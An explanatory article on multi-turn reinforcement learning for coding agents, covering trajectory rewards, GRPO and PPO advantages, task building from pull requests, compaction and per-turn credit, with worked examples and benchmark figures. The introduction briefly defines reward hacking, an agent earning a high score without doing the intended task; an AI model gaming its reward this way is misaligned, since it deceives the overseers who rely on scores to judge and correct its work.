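# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agents: final rewards, credit for each turn, and self-improvement in coding

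## What is multi-turn reinforcement learning, and how does it differ from prompting a model once?

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out tasks that take many steps. The model acts, receives a reply from an outside system, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches its step limit. Training then uses a score for the attempt to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions that tend to lead to high scores become more likely. Researchers use the method to train agents, which are language models that work through tools such as a search engine or a command line. Many papers call it agentic reinforcement learning. The term "multi-turn" is used loosely. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) point out in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that some papers apply it to a model answering a single question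 with a tool's help.

Software engineering is well suited to testing these methods because commands have visible effects and a project's tests can score the result automatically. It is also the easiest setting in which to study two of the field's larger questions, reward hacking and self-improvement. In reward hacking, which sometimes happens, an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. A coding agent can also, in principle, work on its own code or training, creating a self-improvement loop in which its output repeatedly changes its later versions.

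### One bug, handled three ways

Suppose a small Python project crashes when it reads the date "25/12/2026" because the code expects the month first. The simplest way to use a language model is to paste the bug report into a prompt and ask for a fix. The model writes one answer. It cannot open the project's files or test its fix, and its weights do not change.

Prompting can also run in a loop. ReAct, an early method of this kind, puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. The program that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory and runs its actions is called the harness (some papers call it a scaffold). A prompted agent can explore the project and run its tests. But Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that prompting alone gives such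 an agent no means of adapting through experience. Its weights stay the same from one attempt to the next, however many bugs it fixes.

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning on single answers changes the model's weights. The model writes several candidate fixes for the same prompt, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring fixes more likely. The verifier may be a test suite, another program, another model or a person. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) makes a practical distinction between preference tuning, where the judge is a learned model, and training with verifiable rewards, where the judge is a program such as a unit test. Training with verifiable rewards produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Each attempt still consists of one prompt, one response and one score, and the model never sees the effect of its answer.

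Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains the model while it works inside the harness. A turn is one complete model output (its reasoning plus a tool call or message) together with the environment's reply. The environment is whatever replies to the model, here the project's files and the command line. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns from the task prompt to the end of the attempt, and producing one is called a rollout. Here is one possible trajectory for the date bug.

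| Turn | What the model does | What the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | `dates.py`, `reader.py`, `test_reader.py` |
| 2 | Runs the failing test with short output | One line: "25/12/2026" does not fit a month-first format |
| 3 | Opens `dates.py`, the wrong file | Code for printing dates, which also uses a month-first format |
| 4 | Changes that format to day-first, a wrong edit | Confirmation that the file has changed |
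| 5 | Reruns the test with the full error and opens `reader.py` | The same failure, which the error traces to a line in `reader.py` |
| 6 | Restores `dates.py`, corrects the format in `reader.py` and submits | The attempt ends |

The verifier then runs the test suite. Every test passes, so the attempt scores 1; if any test had failed, it would have scored 0. A single score for the whole attempt is called a trajectory-level reward.

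### States, actions and rewards

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard terms of reinforcement learning for an agent like this one. The state is everything true of the environment at a given moment, including the file system, the source code and the running processes. The model never sees the whole state. It sees observations, which are the text that commands print, including errors and exit codes. The first observation is the task description. An action is the command the model writes, along with any reasoning before it. The history is all the observations and actions so far. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that takes the history and gives a probability to each possible next action.

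At turn 3 of the example, the faulty line in `reader.py` is part of the state but not yet part of the history. The policy therefore has to choose a file before the history shows which one holds the bug.

A reward is a number that the environment or verifier attaches to an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Golubev and colleagues set every reward to zero until the end, so the return equals the final score. Other designs also reward progress along the way, and may weight later rewards slightly less. A turn-level signal is a reward or an estimate of credit for one particular turn. In all these designs, training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over tasks and over the chance involved in each attempt. Designers also limit the length of an attempt. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*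 (2026), the agent has at most a fixed number of turns, after which a verifier scores the trajectory.

### Each token as an action, or each turn

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which leaves a choice about what counts as an action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives a token-level definition. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added at the end. Each action fully determines the new state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. This setup is a Markov decision process, a problem in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

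That description suits a model writing a proof or a single block of code. It fits an agent badly, because tool outputs and user replies enter the text from outside, and the same command can return different results if, for example, a web page has changed or a test times out. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) identifies this as the point where the deterministic assumption fails.

The turn-level version, formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), treats each complete output as one action and assumes that the agent sees only part of the state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, uses the token-level version for reasoning tasks and the turn-level version for agents. Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for an outcome. For agents, this can be done at two levels, first by finding which turn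 mattered and then by finding which tokens mattered within it.

Both versions describe the same model. If $h_t$ is the history at the start of turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the model's output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_i \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the turn and $a_{t,<i}$ is the tokens before it. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the two versions give the same return if the rewards and stopping rules match and there is no discounting. The direction that makes a turn more probable is also the sum of the directions that make its tokens more probable. The choice between the versions therefore doesn't change the goal of training, but it matters when an algorithm has to estimate credit from limited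 data or decide how far a single update may move the policy.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The policy gradient is the basic method for learning from scores. The policy attempts tasks many times. For each action in each attempt, the training program computes which direction to move the weights to make that action more probable in that situation. It multiplies this direction by a number for how well things went, averages the results over the attempts, and moves the weights a small distance in the averaged direction.

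A short derivation shows why this raises the expected return. The expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories, each one's return multiplied by its probability. For a given trajectory the return is fixed, so the weights matter only through the probability. That probability is a long product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each reply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they vanish when one differentiates. What remains is

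$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected return, and $A_t$ for the number that says how well things went. In REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, $A_t$ is just the return of the whole attempt. Subtracting a baseline, such as the return one would normally expect in that situation, makes the update less noisy and leaves its average direction unchanged.

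With the right baseline, $A_t$ becomes the advantage, which is the average return if the policy takes this action and then continues as usual, minus the average return from the same history before it has chosen an action. Suppose the policy fixes the date bug in four out of ten attempts that continue from the end of turn 4, but in eight out of ten once it has issued the command of turn 5. Turn 5 then has an advantage of 0.4. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

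In practice nobody knows the true averages, so algorithms have to estimate the advantage. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most algorithms that learn from the current policy's own attempts share this advantage-weighted form and differ mainly in how they make the estimate. *C3* (2026) addresses one estimation error, in which a small share of tokens that show undesirable behaviour receive a positive advantage and so become more likely.

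### Why training skips the environment's text

A trajectory contains text from both the policy and the environment. In the 50,000 command-line trajectories used for training in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), about 45% of the tokens came from the environment. Training software processes a trajectory as one long string and computes a loss, the quantity that training reduces, for each token. By default, it would treat the environment's tokens as if the policy had chosen them. In the date example, the successful attempt would then make the model more likely to write the error message of turn 5 itself.

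The derivation above already rules this out, since the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. In code, a mask multiplies the loss by one on the model's own tokens and by zero on everything else. The mask affects only what the model learns to produce. The error message stays in the history, so the model still receives it as input before acting.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the mask in a system that learns to answer questions using a search engine. A model with seven billion parameters (weights) answered correctly 43.1% of the time with the mask and 34.3% without it, averaged over seven sets of questions. The comparison covers one model and one training algorithm, but the masked version did better on all seven sets.

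Learning to predict the environment's replies can still be useful. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues tested this in the stage before reinforcement learning, when the model learns by imitating expert trajectories. They trained one version to predict only the expert's actions and another to predict the terminal's replies as well, then put both through identical reinforcement learning with the usual mask. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the four-billion-parameter model that had learned both solved 7.2% of tasks on a single try, against 5.6% for the other. At eight billion parameters, the model that had learned both did slightly worse on a single try (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when each model had sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%).

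Lu and colleagues add the prediction to the reinforcement learning stage as a separate loss alongside the usual one. For a small model, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, from 70.0% to 77.9%. In both methods, the model learns the reply as a fact about the environment, and the advantage never multiplies the loss on those tokens. The mask keeps training from treating a tool's output as a decision to be rewarded or penalized.

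### Two standard algorithms

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) discourages the policy from drifting far from the version that produced its training data, which the basic update does not do. This drift happens because attempts take a lot of compute to generate, so training programs often take several steps on the same batch, and each step changes the policy further. PPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once their ratio has moved outside a narrow band in the direction the advantage favours, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it. PPO usually calculates advantages using a critic, a second learned model that predicts future reward from the current state. The critic makes a new prediction at every token, so different parts of one attempt can receive different advantages. However, the critic is another network to train, typically as large as the policy, and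 Zhang's survey describes accurate critics for long texts as notoriously hard to train.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, keeps the limit on the ratio and drops the critic. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. Attempts above the average receive a positive advantage and attempts below it a negative one, usually after division by the spread of the scores. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. This method takes little compute and needs only a way to score finished attempts, but it doesn't separate good turns from bad ones within an attempt. If the six-turn attempt beats its group's average, the wrong edit at turn 4 is reinforced as much as the right edit at turn 6. If all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

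### What changes when there are many turns

An action in a multi-turn task changes the situation for later actions. The edit at turn 4 changed a file on disk, and every later turn started from the changed project. If turn 6 had corrected `reader.py` without changing `dates.py`, the reported bug would have been gone, but the program would have printed dates in the wrong order and some other test might well have failed. Mistakes also stay in the history, so a wrong guess about the cause of a bug can influence later turns.

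The agent also gets feedback during the attempt, which gives it a chance to recover, as it did in the example after seeing the full error message at turn 5. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an eight-billion-parameter model on software tasks with different limits on tool calls. With 10 calls per attempt, the success rate stayed at 3% after training. With 40, training raised it from 4% to 22%. They also raised the limit on text length from about 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the extra calls may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the untrained model did little better with the higher limits, which suggests that it had to learn to use feedback.

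Ren and colleagues examined a critic's reward predictions, which estimate the chance of success, across about 2,000 trajectories from a search agent's training run. In the median trajectory, 89.5% of the variation in these predictions was between turns, and the rest was within turns, while the model was writing.

How long such attempts become depends heavily on the task. Zhang's survey gives these typical ranges:

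| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household games and simulated shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

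Multi-turn training differs from single-turn training in how many times the environment responds. Text length alone does not separate them, because a hard competition problem can take as many tokens as a household game. Software work involves both many turns and long text. In one SWE-bench set-up in the survey, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

In an attempt that long, a final score of 0 or 1 carries very little information about any one step. A failed attempt may contain one bad command and dozens of sensible ones, and GRPO discourages them all equally. Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell which steps were at fault. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from cases where the agent lacked the information to do better, and both from exploration that was worth doing although it found nothing. Opening `dates.py` at turn 3 looks like reasonable exploration, given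 the file's name. Editing it at turn 4, without checking whether the failing test used it at all, looks more like a poor decision. Both turns receive the same final score, which is why some researchers try to give each turn its own credit.

The noise in the update depends on the number of turns, but Zhang points out that it also depends on the baseline, how the effects of different actions are correlated, and which trajectories the policy happens to produce. Having a hundred turns therefore doesn't necessarily make learning a hundred times harder.

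## How is a coding agent trained when only its final result is scored?

The standard way to train a coding agent gives each attempt a single score, usually 1 if the finished code passes the tests and 0 if not. Training requires thousands of tasks with reliable tests, several attempts at each task, and a rule for turning the scores into updates to the model. Golubev and colleagues describe an early system of this kind, which the AI company Nebius built in 2025. Later systems are much larger but follow the same basic steps.

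### From a merged code change to a task

Many training tasks begin as real bug fixes. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a developer usually submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge. A pull request that links to a bug report and adds a test contains nearly everything a task needs. The task builder installs the code from just before the fix in a container, an isolated environment that starts afresh for each attempt. The agent gets the bug report but not the developer's fix, and the builder uses the new test to score the result.

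One of Nebius's tasks comes from DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user reported that the function `get_shape()` still returned ten after they cut a dataset from ten rows to nine. The developer's fix added one line. The new test repeats the user's steps and checks that the function returns nine.

A fail-to-pass test must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Many tasks also have pass-to-pass tests, which cover features that already work and must pass both before and after the fix. They detect fixes that break something else. The builder runs all the tests on the old code and again with the developer's fix, and rejects the task if any result is wrong. The builder also repeats the runs because some tests give different results on the same code, for example when they call an outside service. Such a test would reward or penalize the agent for luck. Golubev and colleagues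 ran the tests 50 times to find the inconsistent ones. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar check with eight reruns.

A task that passes these checks can still be unfair if, for example, its test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks whose error messages suggested this problem. They also removed tasks whose fixes touched more than seven files or had 500 or more lines, and tasks that a language model had rated as unclear or badly tested. This left 7,249 of the 21,336 tasks. When a pull request has no adequate bug report, Xiaomi has a language model write one from the fix, with instructions to leave out details that would reveal the solution.

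Tasks built from pull requests are limited to changes that somebody recorded. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from working code instead. An agent chooses a feature of an existing program, deletes the code behind it and describes the behaviour to restore. The deleted code becomes the reference solution, and running it supplies the expected results for the tests. Each task's tests then run in six fresh containers. They must fail in the two containers without the deleted code and pass in the four where it has been restored. After further checks, including a search for leaked solutions, the researchers had 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution changes 142 lines.

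Ye and colleagues also tested whether this checking helps. They trained the same model on filtered sets of three sizes, and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and checks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the model scored 17.6% after training on 1,000 filtered tasks, 19.1% with 3,000 and 21.7% with all 5,545. With the 8,000 unchecked tasks it scored 17.1%, slightly less than with 1,000 filtered ones. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the model scored only 0.6 points higher with the full filtered set than with the unchecked one. The experiment removed every check at once, so we can't tell which checks matter most.

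### Turning four attempts into an update

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the date bug from the previous section, each in its own container. Attempt A is the six-turn trajectory described there.

| Attempt | What happens | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edits `dates.py` by mistake, then restores it and corrects `reader.py` | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Finds the faulty line in `reader.py` at once but mistypes the new format | 0 | −0.58 |
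| C | Edits `dates.py` and submits without rerunning the test | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Repeats the same search until it runs out of turns | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO calculates the advantage of attempt $i$ from its score $R_i$, the group's average score $\bar{R}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

The average here is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from it:

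$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} = 0.433$$

The success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

GRPO gives all the model's tokens in an attempt the same advantage, so the wrong edit at turn 4 of attempt A and the right edit at turn 6 both receive +1.73. In attempt B, the typing mistake and the search that found the faulty line both receive −0.58.

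Such errors can average out over many attempts. Suppose that attempts containing the wrong edit succeed 10% of the time, compared with 25% for attempts in general. With the same average and spread as above, the wrong edit's average advantage is (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.35. Over time, training makes the edit less likely, even though this group makes it more likely. The method's weakness is that it needs many attempts to distinguish such a difference from chance. Golubev and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge, since spreading one estimate over thousands of tokens can make the updates noisy and inefficient.

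Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results a large weight. If one attempt in ten had succeeded, its advantage would have been 3.0. CodeMidas and MiMo-V2.6 omit the division, so the advantages in the earlier example would be 0.75 and −0.25. Without the division, tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves count for less relative to tasks it solves about half the time.

### Choosing which attempts to learn from

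If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero. A policy that fixes the bug a quarter of the time will get the same score on all four attempts in 32% of groups. With 16 attempts per group, all the scores match only 1% of the time, which is one reason to use larger groups. Nebius used 10 attempts per task, MiMo-V2.6 used 16 and CodeMidas used 32.

Training programs normally discard groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. This saves the compute needed to train on those attempts, but not the compute used to generate them. Ye and colleagues therefore had a strong model attempt each task several times before training, and kept only the tasks with mixed results. Partway through training, Golubev and colleagues similarly dropped tasks that the policy already solved two-thirds of the time and tasks it had never solved, which left 2,028 tasks.

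The starting model also has to succeed sometimes. Nebius began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. The team had the model attempt each training task ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, skipping any turn that had caused a formatting error. This warm-up raised the score to 20%.

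Discarding attempts can also do harm. Some developers drop any attempt that exceeds the length limit because they consider its score unreliable. Golubev and colleagues found that in many of these attempts, the agent was stuck in a loop, as in attempt D. Without them, nothing in the training data penalized looping, so it could become more common.

### The results of Nebius's agent

After the warm-up, Nebius ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in two stages. The first allowed 40 turns per attempt, and the second allowed 80 turns and twice as much text. Each attempt received a single score based on whether it succeeded, with a deduction for each turn past the tenth.

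The first stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.5% to 35.7%, and the second raised it to 39.0%. The first stage also raised scores on new bugs that were not in the training data, from 22.5% to 36.5% on a set from May and from 21.0% to 31.2% on a set from June. After the second stage, these scores were 35.0% and 31.7%, changes within the margin of error. The final model was also tested with a context window twice as large as the first-stage model's, which may account for some of its extra 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence that the first stage improved the model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the second did.

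### When the policy changes during an attempt

Nebius's system was synchronous, meaning it finished every attempt in a round before updating the weights. This keeps the data current, but one slow attempt can leave most of the hardware idle. The delay grows with the variety of tasks. In the MiMo-V2.6 run, which drew tasks from 25 sources, the average attempt took 66 times as long for the slowest source as for the quickest.

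Larger systems are usually asynchronous, meaning they keep generating attempts while the model trains. Once MiMo-V2.6's training program has enough finished attempts for an update, it interrupts the unfinished ones and resumes them with the new weights. A single attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy, which violates the basic policy gradient's assumption that the current policy produced the data.

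The usual correction multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its old probability. PPO limits the same ratio. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. Very large or small ratios make the updates unstable. MiMo-V2.6's training initially excluded tokens with ratios below 0.2 or above 5.

Sampling attempts in groups makes the delay worse. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompactionRL* that GRPO cannot calculate any advantages until the slowest attempt in a group has finished, and by then the policy may have changed. They instead use PPO, with a single attempt per task and a critic to estimate the advantages.

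Even without any delay, the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to this because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token uses. Xiaomi's system records the experts each token used during generation and uses the same ones in training.

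Xiaomi also found that it had to freeze the router, which chooses the experts. In a test run that trained the router as well, the share of almost unused experts in one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. Putting back the original router restored the balance without changing the model's benchmark results, so the problem was in the router, not the experts.

### Loss of exploration

A policy learns by comparing different attempts, so it has to keep producing varied ones. In long training runs, its choices often become increasingly predictable, a problem known as entropy collapse. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the coding-agent company Cognition, traces part of the problem to very unlikely tokens. The paper explains that these tokens often belong to attempts that have gone off track and will probably fail.

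Suppose the policy gives token X a probability of 60%, Y 39% and Z 1%. It chooses Z, and the attempt fails. Training lowers the internal score from which the model calculates Z's probability and raises the scores of X and Y in proportion to their current probabilities. X's score rises by 0.60 units for every 0.39 that Y's rises, so X becomes more likely relative to Y, although the attempt contained no evidence about either. Over many updates, this makes the most likely choices even more likely.

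Pan and colleagues found that top-p sampling helps considerably. With this method, the model chooses each token from only the most likely candidates, with just enough candidates for their probabilities to add up to a set total, such as 97%. In the example, it would never choose Z.

Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens, which slightly raises the chance of choosing each remaining token and creates a mismatch between the sampling and training probabilities. MiMo-V2.6 corrects this by recording which tokens were available at each point and calculating the training probabilities over the same set. Nebius had no such correction when a software upgrade in the middle of training turned on similar filters by default. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered once the team turned the filters off.

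### Attempts longer than the context window

A long attempt can fill the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which the model summarizes its progress and the summary replaces most of the earlier history. Anything the summary omits is lost unless the agent finds it again. When Li and colleagues kept the agent model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

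Their method trains the policy to write its own summaries. When the context window is nearly full, the policy writes a summary and continues with that summary and its last two turns. The attempt's final score is the reward for everything the policy wrote, including the summaries, which get no separate reward for quality. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and tested it on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. All four versions below used compaction during the test.

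| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the text of the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained with compaction and on the summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came without training on the summaries, while nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from that training. The full method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with a context window twice as long, which scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified when tested without compaction.

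An agent can also learn when to summarize. A good time is at the end of a stage, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the fix. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, found that their starting model rarely did this, even with instructions. They first trained it to imitate 1,052 attempts in which a stronger model had corrected its decisions, then used GRPO with test results as the only reward. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after imitation and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning. The share of summaries that failed to give a next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2% during reinforcement learning.

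Much of this improvement was probably in general coding ability. When the researchers made the harness ignore the trained model's requests to summarize, its score fell by only 1.9 points with a budget of $4 per task. With a budget of $0.10 it fell by 19.9 points, so summarizing mainly made the agent cheaper to run.

Commercial developers also use this technique. Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that summaries let Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor, learn from attempts much longer than its context window. SWE-1.7 also learned to summarize its own state.

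### Larger runs and stronger starting models

The results below come from Xiaomi's two reports and from Cognition's accounts of SWE-1.7 and its successor, SWE-2. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark.

| Developer | Model before this training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSWE | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, before reinforcement learning | DeepSWE | 48.7% | 65.7% |
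| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, before reinforcement learning | DeepSWE | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| Cognition | Kimi K2.7 Code (became SWE-1.7) | FrontierCode | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Cognition | Kimi K3 (became SWE-2) | FrontierCode | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Cognition | Kimi K3 (became SWE-2) | DeepSWE | 68.5% | 73.0% |

Comparing a model's scores before and after training is more reliable than comparing scores from different developers, because the harness affects the score. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples raised the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. When Xiaomi tested the same model without this training in seven harnesses, its score ranged from 36.4% to 60.6%.

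The first row of the table is the CodeMidas experiment. All of its training tasks involved restoring a missing feature, but the model also improved at other kinds of work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to build a whole program, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

*MiMo-V2.6* shows how large such training has become. The Pro model has about a trillion parameters. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts and around three billion tokens. About two-thirds of the tasks were coding, and the rest included office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. For Pro, 44% of the cost went to generating the attempts, 44% to training on them, and the rest to grading.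 Some of the grading compared the quality of solutions that had already passed the tests, so the training did not rely on test scores alone.

The skills carried over to unfamiliar harnesses. In a separate experiment, the model trained in four simple harnesses, and its average DeepSWE score in three others rose from about 50% to 66%.

However, most of the improvement between Xiaomi's model generations came before reinforcement learning. The previous Pro model scored 19.0% on DeepSWE. Its successor, which had already trained on many examples of agents at work, scored 58.4% before reinforcement learning and gained another 14.2 points from it.

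Cognition's results suggest that this training can still help a model that has already had a lot of it. The company built SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7, an openly available model whose developers had already used extensive reinforcement learning. Further training added 12.2 points on FrontierCode, 8.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which more reinforcement learning stops helping.

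Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a second test that started from a stronger model, Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters and had also been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition tripled its number of training environments and used a single final score, success minus a penalty for cost. The gains were smaller, between 4.5 and 5.8 points on the four benchmarks it reported. That could mean returns are diminishing, but the two runs also differed in their starting models, data and rewards.

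## How can individual turns be given their own credit?

The systems in the previous section give every turn of an attempt the same credit. Separating good turns from bad ones requires either scores for individual turns or an estimate of how much each turn changed the chance of success.

### Three places to put a reward

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, distinguish three types of reward. A terminal reward scores only the outcome. A delayed reward also counts intermediate results, such as a successful search, but combines everything into one number at the end. Per-turn rewards score each turn separately.

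Suppose an agent searches an encyclopedia in its first turn and answers a question in its second. A search that finds the answer earns a reward of 0.5, and a correct answer earns 1.

| Attempt | Search | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Finds the answer: 0.5 | Wrong: 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | Finds nothing useful: 0 | Right, from memory: 1 | 1 |

The terminal reward would be 0 for attempt P and 1 for attempt Q. The delayed rewards and the per-turn rewards each add up to 0.5 for P and 1 for Q. Their totals match for every possible attempt, so the same policy is best under both.

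The policy still learns different things from these two attempts. With the delayed reward, GRPO gives an advantage of −1 to every token the model wrote in P, including the good search, and +1 to every token it wrote in Q, including the useless search.

MT-GRPO, the method that Wei and colleagues designed for per-turn rewards, compares searches with searches and answers with answers. P's search then has an advantage of +1 and its answer −1, and Q's are the reverse. An early turn also affects what comes later, so the method credits turn $k$ with a mixture of its own advantage and the later ones:

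$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^{I}_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^{O}$$

Here $K$ is the number of turns, $A^{I}_l$ is the advantage of turn $l$'s intermediate reward and $A^{O}$ is the advantage of the outcome. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later advantages count. With $\alpha = 0.5$, P's search gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its answer gets −1.

Given enough attempts, the agent could learn much the same thing from the delayed reward. Its choice of answer can't affect a search reward it has already received, so including that reward in the answer's updates only adds noise that averages out to zero. Per-turn rewards remove this noise. MT-GRPO also scales each kind of reward separately and shrinks the later ones, so it no longer optimizes exactly the same total reward.

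Many tasks provide no intermediate rewards. In the date-bug task, for example, the agent gets no separate score for opening `reader.py`. The methods below differ mainly in where they get a score for each turn.

### Adding up the scores that follow

Individual turns are easiest to credit when the environment can score the work after each one. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Kevin to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. Each task supplies a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster one in CUDA, a lower-level language for NVIDIA's chips. After each draft, the model receives an error message or the measured speed and tries again.

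A program compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup:

$$S = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} \times \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

A correct kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch therefore scores 0.8, and one that runs 1.2 times as fast scores 1.5.

Suppose an attempt has three turns that score 0, 0.8 and 1.5. If each turn gets only its own score, the first draft earns nothing, even if it contained the idea behind the third. If every turn gets the best score in the attempt, all three earn 1.5 and training can't tell them apart. Kevin's rule is a compromise. Each turn gets its own score plus the later scores, which shrink by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every turn of distance:

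$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

With a discount of 0.4, the last turn gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4. The first gets 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56. Baronio and colleagues also tried a discount of 0.8, and tried using the largest discounted score instead of the sum.

| Rule | Turn 1 (scores 0) | Turn 2 (scores 0.8) | Turn 3 (scores 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
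| Best score in the attempt | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum, discount 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Sum, discount 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Maximum, discount 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
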